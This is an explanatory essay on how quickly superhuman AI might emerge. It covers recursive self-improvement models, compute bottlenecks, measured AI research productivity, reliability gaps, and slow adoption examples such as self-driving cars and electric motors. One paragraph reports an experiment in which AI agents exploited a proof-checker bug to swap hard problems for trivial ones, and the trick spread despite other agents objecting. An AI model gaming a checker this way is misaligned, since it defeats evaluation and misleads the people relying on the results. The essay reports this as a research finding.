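Once a new method beats LLMs at something important, its developers still have to check that it keeps working at larger scales, train a full-size system, correct its weaknesses and probably find further improvements before they have a superhuman system. Existing data centres would greatly shorten some of this work. They would help much less where researchers have to wait for one result before planning the next experiment, or where the method needs a new kind of chip.

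### From a small test to a full-size system

Small tests benefit the most from having many chips. A company with 100,000 chips can try hundreds of variants of a method at once, while a small group has to try a few at a time. The company wouldn't have to build anything first, because AI developers already use most of their research compute for experiments, and it could postpone some of those to try a promising method. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Josh You that OpenAI used 10% of its research compute for final training runs in 2024 and 90% for experiments.

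Scaling up is harder to rush. Because small tests can mislead, researchers usually want to see the result at one size before they pay for a larger run. Going from 10²² to 10²⁶ operations in tenfold steps takes four more rounds. If each round took a month to run and analyse, the process would take four months, however many chips the company owned. Some abilities may also appear only at the larger scales. Forethought points to suggestive evidence that reinforcement learning works poorly below a certain scale, because a model has to succeed occasionally before training can strengthen whatever led to success.

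If the method needed as much compute as LLMs do, a small group would struggle most with the full training run. At 40% of their maximum speed, 100,000 H100s would take about a month to perform 10²⁶ operations, roughly the size of a leading run today. Ten H100s would need 800 years. But adding chips has diminishing returns, because the chips spend more of their time passing data to one another. A method in which each step of learning had to wait for the previous one, as in the old LSTMs, would gain even less from extra chips. Genewein and colleagues also mention that a new paradigm might run on different hardware, such as chips that imitate the brain's electrical pulses. Today's data centres would then be little help, and the developers would have to wait for factories to produce the new hardware.

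The next stage is correcting the system's weaknesses. For LLMs, the training that follows text prediction has begun to use as much compute as text prediction itself, or more. Data centres speed up this stage wherever software can generate practice tasks and check the answers, but they help little with weaknesses that nobody knows how to measure.

### DeepMind's four routes beyond AGI

In a DeepMind report published in June 2026 and since revised, Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superhuman AI. Developers could keep increasing compute, data and model size, or they could find a new paradigm. Large numbers of AGI agents could work together so well that the group became superhuman, just as a research institute can solve problems that no single scientist could. AI could also improve itself. Genewein and colleagues expect progress on several routes at once, with gains on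 one helping the others.

They divide new paradigms into evolutions and shifts. Evolutions add parts to the current approach, such as a much larger working memory or the ability to keep learning after release. According to their report, researchers agree fairly broadly that the current approach won't reach AGI without such additions. Shifts replace something more basic, such as the architecture or the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training. A shift might greatly reduce the data or energy that AI needs, or remove limits on what present architectures can compute. But they call predicting shifts and their effects "near impossible", and they give no dates or probabilities. Their report therefore supports the possibility of a discovery like the one Byrnes expects, but offers very little evidence about how quickly it would lead to superhuman AI.

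They do suggest that any shift is likely to happen after developers have run out of ways to improve the current approach. If so, AI companies would already own enormous data centres that were no longer producing much progress, and would have a strong reason to use them for whatever approach looked most promising.

A group of AIs could become a superhuman system without a new paradigm and without any single AI above human level. Copies of one system could exchange information much faster than people do, so one coordinating agent could direct a very large organisation without layers of managers. But human organisations benefit from combining people with different knowledge, and nobody yet knows how much of that benefit a group of near-identical copies would get.

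### Seven things that could slow progress

Genewein and colleagues list seven possible frictions and, for each, what might overcome it.

| Friction | How it would slow progress | What might overcome it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Good training material runs out | Simulations, practice by trial and error, AI-generated data |
| Money and resources | Investment, chips and energy can't keep growing fast enough | Income from AI, greater efficiency |
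| Limits of neural networks | Today's methods can't reach AGI | Additions to them, or a new paradigm |
| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort than the last | AI that does research |
| Abstraction barrier | AI trained on human concepts can't form new ones | Learning from direct experience, large groups of agents |
| Evaluation | Nobody can measure general superhuman ability quickly | AI that helps to write and run tests |
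| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents, public opposition or regulation hold developers back | Competition between companies and between states |

They leave open how large each friction is, but they worry relatively little about research getting harder. Economists have estimated that keeping up the historical pace of improvement in chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people takes decades, but a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers within hours by taking chips away from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the same budget would pay for that increase after about 15 months.

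The abstraction barrier resembles Byrnes's ceiling on LLMs. Genewein and colleagues think a modern model would be very unlikely to work its way to general relativity if its training data were just as large but contained only the science known before Newton. Nobody can test this properly, because far too little text survives from that period. Even if the barrier is real, they think large groups of human-level agents might still become superhuman together.

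Evaluation could become a more immediate problem. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment by Paglieri and colleagues (2026), in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent discovered that a bug in the automatic proof checker let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the others. If AI systems were using a faulty test like this one to improve AI, more compute would mostly produce systems better at exploiting the fault.

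### The mathematics of AI improving AI

AI can help build better AI by writing code and designing models, by producing training data, or by dividing research among specialised agents. Most forecasts of a fast takeoff depend on this, though Byrnes's does not. In the simplest version, AI does all the research, the number of chips is fixed, and software that is twice as good does twice as much research on the same chips.

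Let r be the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, meaning all the research done so far. If r is 1, doubling all past effort doubles software quality. If r is 0.5, past effort has to grow fourfold. In general, each doubling of quality takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before, while the AI researchers doing the work are twice as productive. Dividing the first by the second shows how the length of a doubling changes:

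length of next doubling ÷ length of last doubling = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1 − r)/r)

The table shows how long five and ten doublings would take if the first took six months. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as good.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Five doublings | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as long | 15.5 years | 512 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | 3.6 years | 12 years |
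| 1 | equally long | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 2 years | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 17 months | 20 months |

When r is above 1, each doubling is shorter than the last by the same factor, so all the doublings together take a finite time. At r = 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than 21 months. Nobody expects that to happen, since something would stop the process first, but software could improve enormously before then.

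Small errors in r greatly change the forecast. Ten doublings take 12 years if r is 0.8 and about three if it is 1.2, and no existing measurement is precise enough to tell those values apart. There is also no reason for r to stay constant. It could fall as researchers use up the easier improvements, or rise if a new paradigm makes more of them available.

### When compute is the bottleneck

The calculation assumes that research speeds up exactly as much as the software improves. But AI researchers need chips for their experiments as well as for their own thinking. If software quality doubles and the number of experiments stays the same, research effort may grow by less than a factor of two. Call that factor 2^b. The ratio then becomes:

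length of next doubling ÷ length of last doubling = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2^b

If thinking and experiments matter equally and only the thinking improves, b could be about 0.5. Progress accelerates only if b × r is more than 1. At r = 2, every doubling would take equally long, instead of 0.71 times as long as the last. At r = 1, each would take 1.41 times as long as the last. If experiments were the only constraint on research, b would be zero and progress would slow down whatever r is.

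How low b would fall in practice is unclear. With more efficient software, many experiments need less compute, so a fixed number of chips can run more of them. A better researcher may also need fewer experiments to reach the same conclusion. But Genewein and colleagues expect even very fast AI researchers to spend time waiting for larger and larger experiments. Whitfill and Wu used differences in the relative prices of research labour and experimental compute to try to estimate how well labour can substitute for compute, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the result as inconclusive.

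Compute seems to matter a lot, since the transformer's advantage grew with it. Forethought calculates from Gundlach and colleagues' figures that algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 7 months from 2017 to 2025, but would have doubled only every 13 months if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations. Even the slower rate came almost entirely from the switch to transformers. So if r has been about 1 while compute was growing, it might be nearer 0.54 with compute fixed, and each doubling would take about 1.8 times as long as the last.

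Forethought also gives a reason to distrust that calculation. If each level of compute makes new kinds of improvement possible, the ones available at 10³² operations could be much better than those researchers have found so far. An explosion might then succeed if it began with far larger data centres, even if one beginning today would fail. The number of chips can also grow, because better AI earns money that can buy more of them. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their theory but expect it to be slower than the software loop.

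### How long each round takes

Equations like these treat improvement as continuous, but a developer has to finish one round of improvement before the next can benefit from it. Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the length of a round, which he calls the generation time, has received too little attention. A system might improve the software around a model in seconds, but pretraining a new model with a better method takes months, and developing a replacement for the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades.

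Ord proves that progress can become infinite in finite time only if the rounds of improvement shorten towards zero fast enough for infinitely many to fit into that time. How much each round achieves matters far less. Suppose every round takes three months, and the first improves AI by a factor of 2, the next by 4, then 8, then 16, and so on. After a year the AI is 1,024 times as good and growth is still accelerating, but progress never becomes infinite. In models of this kind, growth is normally faster than exponential but never infinite, whereas the usual equations hardly allow for such growth.

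In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described how rounds of improvement might get shorter. If AIs took over the work of improving chips, each doubling of chip speed would also double the speed of their research. If the first doubling took two years, the next would take one year and the one after that six months, and speed would become infinite after four years. In practice, chip factories make this impossible. The fastest improvement loops have a different weakness, because they change only a small part of the system. An agent that repeatedly rewrites its own supporting software would probably soon run out of improvements if the underlying model stayed the same.

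Ord considers it plausible that progress would accelerate while AI was shortening the rounds, continue at a steady, much faster exponential rate once they couldn't get any shorter, and finally level off, perhaps well below any ultimate limit to intelligence because of the architecture or the training data. On this view, a new method's training time would be one of the most important facts about it. If Byrnes is right that training a brain-like AI would take a few weeks on ten chips, each round could be much shorter than for LLMs, even if it achieved no more.

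Ord warns that measuring a few months of accelerating progress can't prove that an explosion has begun, since that depends on what happens later, and that a few months of slowing progress can't rule one out. He also warns that progress could be dangerously fast without any explosion. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed-up then stayed constant, every year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

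### Whether more AI researchers would find more ideas

In *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), Liang argues that adding AI researchers wouldn't help with the hardest part of research. He starts from Amdahl's law, a rule about computers that work in parallel. If a fraction s of a job has to happen in sequence and N processors share the rest, then:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/N)

If a tenth of a job has to happen in sequence, even an unlimited number of processors can make it only ten times as fast. Liang thinks new ideas are the sequential part of research, because each depends on understanding the results of the one before. Routine work, such as tuning a model's settings or speeding up code, can be done in parallel.

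Liang's argument still leaves room for a fast takeoff because it covers the number of researchers but not their speed. He accepts that an AI that thought 100 times as fast as a person could do a year of sequential thinking in under four days. He also offers little evidence for his argument. His model assumes that a fixed share of decisions needs fresh human judgement, and his simulations show what follows from that assumption but don't test it. He extends the conclusion from people directing AI to AI doing research by itself, which needs a separate argument.

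Parallel work can help when nobody knows which of many ideas is right. Suppose an advance requires five discoveries in a row, each hidden among 100 candidates that each take a month to test. One team would need about 21 years on average, while a hundred teams would need five months. They couldn't finish sooner because each discovery has to be made before the search for the next can begin. Liang is right in this limited sense. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort, in which people passed key ideas between teams of agents, involved both parallel and sequential work.

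Liang names the conditions that would remove his bottleneck. He thinks the most likely is AI that learns permanently as it works, so that what was new at the start of a project becomes routine before the end. Byrnes expects this ability, among others, from a brain-like method, and other researchers are trying to add it to LLMs.

### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

Cunningham and colleagues, most of them economists, tried to work out whether AI already improves itself strongly enough to keep accelerating. They define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that would speed up even if the number of human researchers and chips stopped growing. Fully automating research doesn't guarantee this, because the difficulty of finding improvements may grow faster than AI's ability to find them.

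Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research, which is equivalent to r when growth is steady, at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. From Epoch AI's data, they estimate that doubling efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 4.5 points. For acceleration to sustain itself, those 4.5 points would have to make AI research about twice as productive, or about 15% more productive per point. Using what AI engineers report about their own productivity, they estimate that the actual gain has been around 9% per point since the launch of coding agents, so doubling efficiency makes research only about one and a half times as productive. They conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough, though it seems to be getting stronger, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

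This conclusion is fragile. Ho later estimated that efficiency grows tenfold a year. Using that figure and keeping the others the same would raise r to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7% a point, below the 9% they estimate. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. Outsiders don't know how large that share now is, so they can't tell how much the growth matters.

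Cunningham and colleagues also describe an indirect way to estimate the 9%. It multiplies the share of the research budget spent on running AI by a measure of how far a better model can replace extra copies of a weaker one. Published values for that measure range from 0.15 to 0.3, so a company would have to spend between half and all of its research budget on running AI to reach the threshold. No company publishes this share, which Cunningham and colleagues list among the figures they would most like to see.

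### What companies and outsiders have measured

The companies' own figures are impressive but hard to convert into a rate of progress. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them roughly four times as productive. Favaro and Clark (2026) report that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. But more code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries, and people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In METR's 2025 randomised trial, described by Liang, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, some with AI and some without. They took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. Those tools are long out of date, and when METR tried to repeat the trial in 2026, so many programmers refused to work without AI that the results were unreliable. In a METR survey, technical workers put their gain at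 1.4 to 2 times, well below the figure from Anthropic's staff.

Anthropic also reports that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research in August 2026, but that the company found no sustained twofold acceleration. These findings are compatible, because if AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the research would go only 1.35 times as fast. METR's outside estimate for October is higher, at roughly twofold, but its plausible range includes 1.35. Even a true doubling wouldn't show that the acceleration sustains itself. To find that out, METR would have to repeat the measurement and see whether the rate kept rising by more than the growth in chips and staff could explain.

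Tests of AI on research tasks give mixed results. Cunningham and colleagues note that recent models generally beat people at optimisation problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but fail most complex debugging problems. Si and colleagues (2025) found that people rated AI's research ideas highly compared with human ones. Trehan and Chopra (2026) found weaknesses in how AI chooses ideas and carries them out.

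Uneven abilities like these could produce a spurt of progress that soon ends. Suppose AI can improve a process that accounts for half the cost of training, but not the process that accounts for the rest. The total cost can then fall by at most half, however good AI becomes. Similarly, engineers who already use 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double that use. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are cheap to check, such as making existing code run faster, and less with new architectures, which are expensive to test properly. This suggests that today's AI would speed up refining a newly discovered method more than finding one.

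The acceleration could also stay narrow. The loop needs AI that is good at improving algorithms, and Cunningham and colleagues show that this ability could keep accelerating even if broader abilities, which may depend on scarce data, do not. AI systems might then get better at mathematics and programming as well as AI research, but remain much less reliable at work that requires human judgement.

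## From a capable model to a dependable product

A system that surpassed people at mathematics and programming would still need a lot of work before a hospital or a bank could rely on it. This work is central to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI will take decades to transform the economy. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute divides a technology's path into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as the LLM, and innovation turns methods into products. Adoption happens when a person, team or firm decides to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process through which use spreads, which may require changes to firms, norms and laws. The table is based on slides about the essay, Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*.

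| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | LLMs | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Trials of how much a product helps its users | Unreliability, the last stretch of product development |
| Adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Time to learn, safety |
| Diffusion | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

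### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades

Early users of a product find faults, developers fix them, and the better product attracts new users who find different faults. Narayanan and Kapoor say this loop took several decades for electricity, computers and the internet, and they expect the same for AI. The loop is slower where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 ways in which organisations make decisions about individuals using predictions, such as how likely someone is to commit a crime. Most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old, and none used transformers.

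Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a sufficiently general AI would make product development unnecessary. They accept that each major advance in computing has reduced the effort of getting a machine to do something new, and that LLMs have made a translation program almost trivial to build. But they point out that social media companies still surround their recommendation models with about a million lines of ordinary code. They also think exam scores exaggerate how ready AI is for real work. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but much of a lawyer's most valuable work, such as preparing a court filing, has no single correct answer and is hard to test.

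In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI would ever automate most of the economy all at once, because once machines do a task, it becomes cheap and people move to tasks that machines can't do yet. They expect more and more jobs to consist of telling AI what to do and keeping it under control. They also think that few real tasks resemble chess, where human limitations let machines win easily. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

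Narayanan and Kapoor call this the median outcome but give no probabilities. They base the figure of "decades" on comparisons with earlier technologies rather than a calculation of how long each stage should take, so its reliability depends on how apt those comparisons are.

Narayanan has since qualified the argument a little. In 2025 he and Kapoor said that it would apply however fast methods improved. But Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers in Seoul, said that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. He still maintains that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, but he now allows that AI's future effects could look very different from its past ones. The essay titles in *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their own work,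 don't suggest that their views have changed more broadly; one from June 2026 is *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*.

### Doing a task once and doing it every time

Narayanan and Kapoor call the main obstacle at the product stage the "capability-reliability gap". Suppose a job takes 20 steps and an AI gets each step right 95% of the time. If it can't correct its mistakes, it completes the job 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). At 99% per step, it would succeed 82% of the time. To fail at only one job in 20, it would have to make no more than about one mistake in 390 steps. These success rates are too low for an AI that can notice and fix some of its mistakes. If it fixed half of them, the 36% would rise to 60%.

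METR's time horizons are much shorter when a model has to succeed more reliably. In December 2025, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person 4 hours 49 minutes. For an 80% chance, the task had to be only 27 minutes long. If the model had made fatal mistakes at a constant rate per minute of work, the 80% figure would have been about 93 minutes. Small slips that add up over a long task therefore can't fully explain the gap, and some fairly short tasks must have been hard for the model for reasons other than their length.

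METR's test suite then contained about 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. So few of them were long that the 95% interval for the longer figure ran from under 2 hours to over 20. Newer models have much longer horizons, which are even harder to measure with such a suite. A suite of this size also couldn't reliably measure a 99% horizon, which many products would need, because two or three faulty tasks would distort the result.

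Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a study Narayanan also worked on, measured reliability separately from average success. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, and ran each task five times. If a model succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts at a task, they define its consistency on that task as:

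consistency = (2p − 1)²

A model that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. One that succeeds four times out of five scores only 0.36. The researchers also reworded the instructions, deliberately made some tools fail and asked each model how confident it was in its work. They found that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose substantially. Most models coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when the researchers reworded a request. Recent models were better at estimating how often they would succeed and broke fewer rules, though the most common violation was still a wrong charge or refund.

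This measure of reliability can hide progress that users would notice. A model that goes from never solving a task to solving it four times out of five becomes much more useful, but its consistency falls from 1 to 0.36. A model that succeeds 99% of the time must score 0.96, so a capable enough model will also be consistent. The study also covers only two kinds of task, with one set of supporting software for each, and doesn't include the models released in autumn 2026.

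How reliable a product has to be depends partly on who checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. Suppose a task takes a person an hour, and checking the AI's version takes ten minutes. At 90% success, the person spends an average of 16 minutes on each task, ten on checking and six on redoing the failures. If checking takes 50 minutes, the average is 56 and the AI saves only four minutes. Programmers can review code before it takes effect, which helps explain why coding assistants spread widely despite their faults.

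### The sepsis tool

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can quickly damage a patient's organs, so early treatment matters. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital records software, built a tool that continually estimates each patient's risk. Hundreds of hospitals were using it by 2021, when Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test in *JAMA Internal Medicine*.

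Researchers examined 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. Epic's tool missed 1,709 of these, or 67%. It flagged 6,971 stays, but only 12% of them involved sepsis, so doctors would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case. Only 183 of the flagged stays involved patients with sepsis whose doctors hadn't given them antibiotics in good time. According to Epic, the tool would score a patient with sepsis higher than a patient without it 76% to 83% of the time. In Michigan it did so 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

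Narayanan and Kapoor trace the failure to the way Epic developed the tool. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. This made the predictions look good on old records, because the prescription already reflected the doctor's suspicion. In a hospital, a warning that depends on treatment having begun comes too late to help. In 2022 the medical news site STAT reported that Epic had revised the tool and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. This should suit the tool better to each hospital, but every hospital then has to repeat part of the development.

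Epic's tool was a conventional statistical model, so its failure is weak evidence about superhuman AI. A more capable system might have spotted the problem with antibiotics before any hospital installed the tool. But hospitals differ in their patients, their record-keeping and how soon their doctors order tests. Old records from one hospital don't show how well a tool will work in another, so someone would still have to compare the tool's warnings with what happened to patients at the new hospital.

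### Twenty years of self-driving cars

Self-driving cars have had much more money and attention, and they still took about two decades to become a regular service.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2004 | The best vehicle in a race run by DARPA, a US military research agency, covers about 7 miles of a desert course of roughly 140 |
| 2005 | Five vehicles finish a 132-mile desert course |
| 2009 | Google starts the project that later becomes Waymo |
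| 2015 | A blind man rides alone in one of Google's cars on public roads in Austin, Texas |
| 2018 | Waymo starts a paid service near Phoenix, mostly with staff behind the wheel |
| 2020 | Waymo opens rides without a driver to the public there |
| 2024 | Waymo opens its San Francisco service to everyone |
| 2025 | Waymo begins to carry the public on freeways |
| February 2026 | Waymo reports more than 400,000 rides a week in six US metropolitan areas |

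Narayanan and Kapoor compare this history with AlphaZero's. Self-driving cars and AlphaZero both improved through a loop in which better performance produced better experience to learn from. AlphaZero could repeat the loop fast enough to master chess in a few hours because losing a game does no harm. A car company can't let an early version crash thousands of times, so it has to expand its trials cautiously.

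Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated in 2016 how much driving it would take to prove that such cars are safe. People in the United States cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is at least that safe, a company would need about 275 million miles without a death:

miles needed ≈ 3 ÷ (deaths per mile)

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. With 2,500 cars it would take six months, but putting that many driverless cars on public roads is already a large deployment, which a company can justify only if it has good reason to trust them. It has to build that trust with smaller fleets first. A major software change could also mean that some of the earlier miles no longer count as evidence.

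Self-driving car companies that hurried did badly. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and Uber sold its self-driving unit two years later. Cruise, owned by General Motors, lost its permit to run driverless cars in California after an accident in 2023, and General Motors stopped funding its taxi service the following year. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that in this industry, safety and commercial success went together.

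The product stage took less than the full twenty years, because for much of that time the cars couldn't drive well enough. The vehicles of 2005 came before modern deep learning, and Waymo's engineers were inventing methods as well as developing a product. It is fairer to count from 2015, when a car could already complete some trips alone. Opening a driverless service to the public in one area took another five years, and expanding it to six areas took about five more. A superhuman system might drive better from the first day and shorten this process a great deal, but its makers would still have to prove to regulators and passengers that it was safe.

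### What developers can learn only from use

Some faults appear only when a product meets conditions its developers didn't foresee. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, describes how Waymo's cars once gathered in a parking lot and honked at one another at night, annoying the neighbors. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot behaved strangely in long conversations, and Narayanan and Kapoor think its developers hadn't expected anyone to talk to it for more than a few turns. A more intelligent developer would foresee more of these situations, but would still have to guess how millions of people will behave.

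Other knowledge exists, but nobody has written it down. An experienced clerk may know which customers always pay late, or which manager really has to approve an order. This knowledge differs between organisations, so an AI has to learn it separately in each one. Privacy rules and trade secrets may prevent developers from combining what it learns across them.

There is also knowledge that nobody has yet, such as whether a new drug is safe or what a tax reform will do. Finding out often requires experiments on people, which societies limit. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra identifies two delays in this argument: developers have to wait for experience to accumulate, and people may not want to be test subjects while a system still has faults.

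### How many tests greater intelligence could save

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, used a simulation to estimate how much time greater intelligence could save in experimental research. Luuk works in research at the drug company Pfizer. His simulated researcher chooses from a pool of ideas, tests them one at a time, and can reach some ideas only after confirming others. Intelligence affects which idea the researcher tests next, but not how long a test takes. If q is the chance of deliberately picking the best idea available, and p is the share of ideas in the pool that would work, then:

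chance that the next test succeeds = q + (1 − q) × p

The first term covers ideas chosen through good judgment, and the second covers lucky choices. Luuk sets q at 0.1 for an ordinary researcher and 0.9 for a superintelligent one. If half the ideas would work, their chances of choosing one that works are 55% and 95%, so the superintelligent researcher makes progress 1.7 times as fast. If only one idea in 20 would work, the chances are 14.5% and 90.5%, and the ratio is 6.2. The ratio can't exceed 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9, however rare good ideas become.

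The table gives the average time each researcher needed to make every discovery within reach, where one unit of time is the length of one test. "Useless ideas" are ideas Luuk added to the pool that could never work.

| Simulated case | Ordinary | Superintelligent | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge already available, no useless ideas added | 22 | 12 | 1.8 |
| The same, with three useless ideas for every real one | 98 | 13 | 7.5 |
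| Little knowledge, nine useless ideas for every real one, digital tests | 90 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| The same, with compulsory approvals | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Little knowledge, nine useless ideas for every real one, physical tests | 88 | 10 | 8.9 |
| The same, with compulsory approvals | 101 | 18 | 5.5 |

In the first row, the easy case, the superintelligent researcher is only 1.8 times as fast as the ordinary one, because even an ordinary researcher soon finds something that works. The speed-up is much larger in the second row, mainly because the ordinary researcher wastes more time, while the superintelligent one takes almost exactly as long as in the first. Luuk argues that a large speed-up therefore needn't mean rapid progress, since even a researcher who chooses perfectly has to wait for every necessary test. In drug development, for example, making a compound takes days or weeks, testing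 whether it is toxic takes weeks or months, and clinical trials take years.

But the same figures could support a more dramatic conclusion. If each physical test took a month and no approvals were needed, the ordinary researcher would take more than seven years and the superintelligent one about ten months. That would be an upheaval in most industries. The ceiling of 9 also follows directly from the values Luuk chose for q. When he compared the superintelligent researcher with a much weaker one, whose q was 0.009, the speed-up in the same physical case was 55.

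Luuk calls the fixed length of a test his strongest assumption. A superhuman scientist might invent an instrument that gives results in a day instead of a month, or an experiment that settles many questions at once. He replies that someone would first have to test the new method, but concedes that later experiments could then go much faster, and that the simulation leaves this out. It also leaves out research teams that run many tests in parallel.

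The approvals matter most for products. Each approval in the digital case takes as long as 20 ordinary tests, and choosing better ideas doesn't shorten it. Approvals make the superintelligent researcher take 4.9 times as long, but the ordinary one only 1.6 times. In a regulated industry, the more AI speeds up development, the larger the share of the remaining time approval takes.

### Ways around slow testing

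Luuk accepts that purely digital work can be an exception. If a test consists of running a program, ten tests might take less than a minute. Second Thoughts makes a similar point about programming, which AI can practise in the laboratory without waiting for customers. It adds that an AI that became superhuman at programming might also acquire general skills useful in other work. This reply is strong for software with a clear purpose that does little harm when it fails, but weaker for much other work on a computer. An AI can write a marketing plan or a contract in seconds, but months may pass before anyone knows whether the plan sold anything or the contract held up in a dispute.

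Simulation can replace some of the slow trials and make the rest safer. In a simulator, Waymo's system can meet the same near-collision thousands of times without endangering anyone. Better AI would probably build better simulators. But developers have to check a simulator against reality, and it is least dependable for situations that nobody has recorded or imagined. A simulator designed to prevent collisions might never have revealed the honking. Developers will therefore still need some real trials wherever a rare failure would be serious.

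A system able to learn on the job might need little product development, as Byrnes expects of a brain-like AI. This reply would change the four-stage account most. Second Thoughts likewise suggests that AI might adapt itself to a job, whereas firms had to reorganise jobs around earlier technologies. One general system could then replace many specialised products, and where privacy allowed, the developer could copy what it learned in one workplace to all the others. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a single breakthrough would make AI learn quickly in every setting. They point out that LLMs can already learn from a few examples in a prompt, but only for a limited set of tasks.

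If such a system arrived, it could remove much of the work of fitting AI to each workplace, but its makers would still need evidence that it was safe. A trainee surgeon who learns unusually fast still operates under supervision at first. A system that keeps learning after its release also creates a new problem, because the version in use is no longer quite the one the regulator tested. Its makers could stop it from learning once it had passed, but they would lose much of the advantage. Or they could try to persuade the regulator to approve the way it learns, which is much harder to test.

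## How businesses and institutions take up a new technology

A firm that buys a dependable product may gain little from it for years, because the product speeds up only part of the work and the rest is still organised around old methods. Economic historians often cite the electric motor as an example. American manufacturers could buy one in the 1880s, but electric motors didn't transform their factories until the 1920s.

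### Forty years of electric motors

Until late in the nineteenth century, a typical factory had one steam engine or water wheel. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how the engine or wheel turned long metal shafts hung from the ceiling on every floor. Leather belts connected the shafts to the machines below, so the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order the work required. All the shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop a whole room.

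Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electric motors in 1883. At first they usually replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. In a textile mill at Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms. The mill could now use power from a dam upriver, but its layout stayed the same. Later, manufacturers gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. They could arrange machines in the order materials passed through the factory only when every machine had its own motor.

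According to David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, this let factories spread out on a single storey, with lighter walls that no longer had to hold up the shafts. Materials moved faster and doubled back less, and a manager could rearrange one department without shutting down the rest. The table combines David and Wright's figures for electric power in 1919 and 1929 with one for 1899 from David (1990), and adds the productivity figures that Devine uses, in which 1879 equals 100.

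| Year | Electric share of factory power | Output per hour of labour | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1919 | just over 50% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | nearly 80% | 322 | 75 |

In the first twenty years, electricity came to supply more than half of factory power, but output per hour rose by only 28% and output per unit of capital fell. In the next ten years, output per hour rose by 72%. Someone who had tracked only electricity's share of factory power would have expected most of the productivity gains too early.

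David and Wright think manufacturers waited mainly because replacing factories that still worked didn't pay. Electricity from the utilities also stayed fairly expensive until about 1914 to 1917. Investment picked up in the 1920s, and many firms built new plants designed for electricity. Devine notes that a number of old plants still used a motor to turn long shafts in the 1960s.

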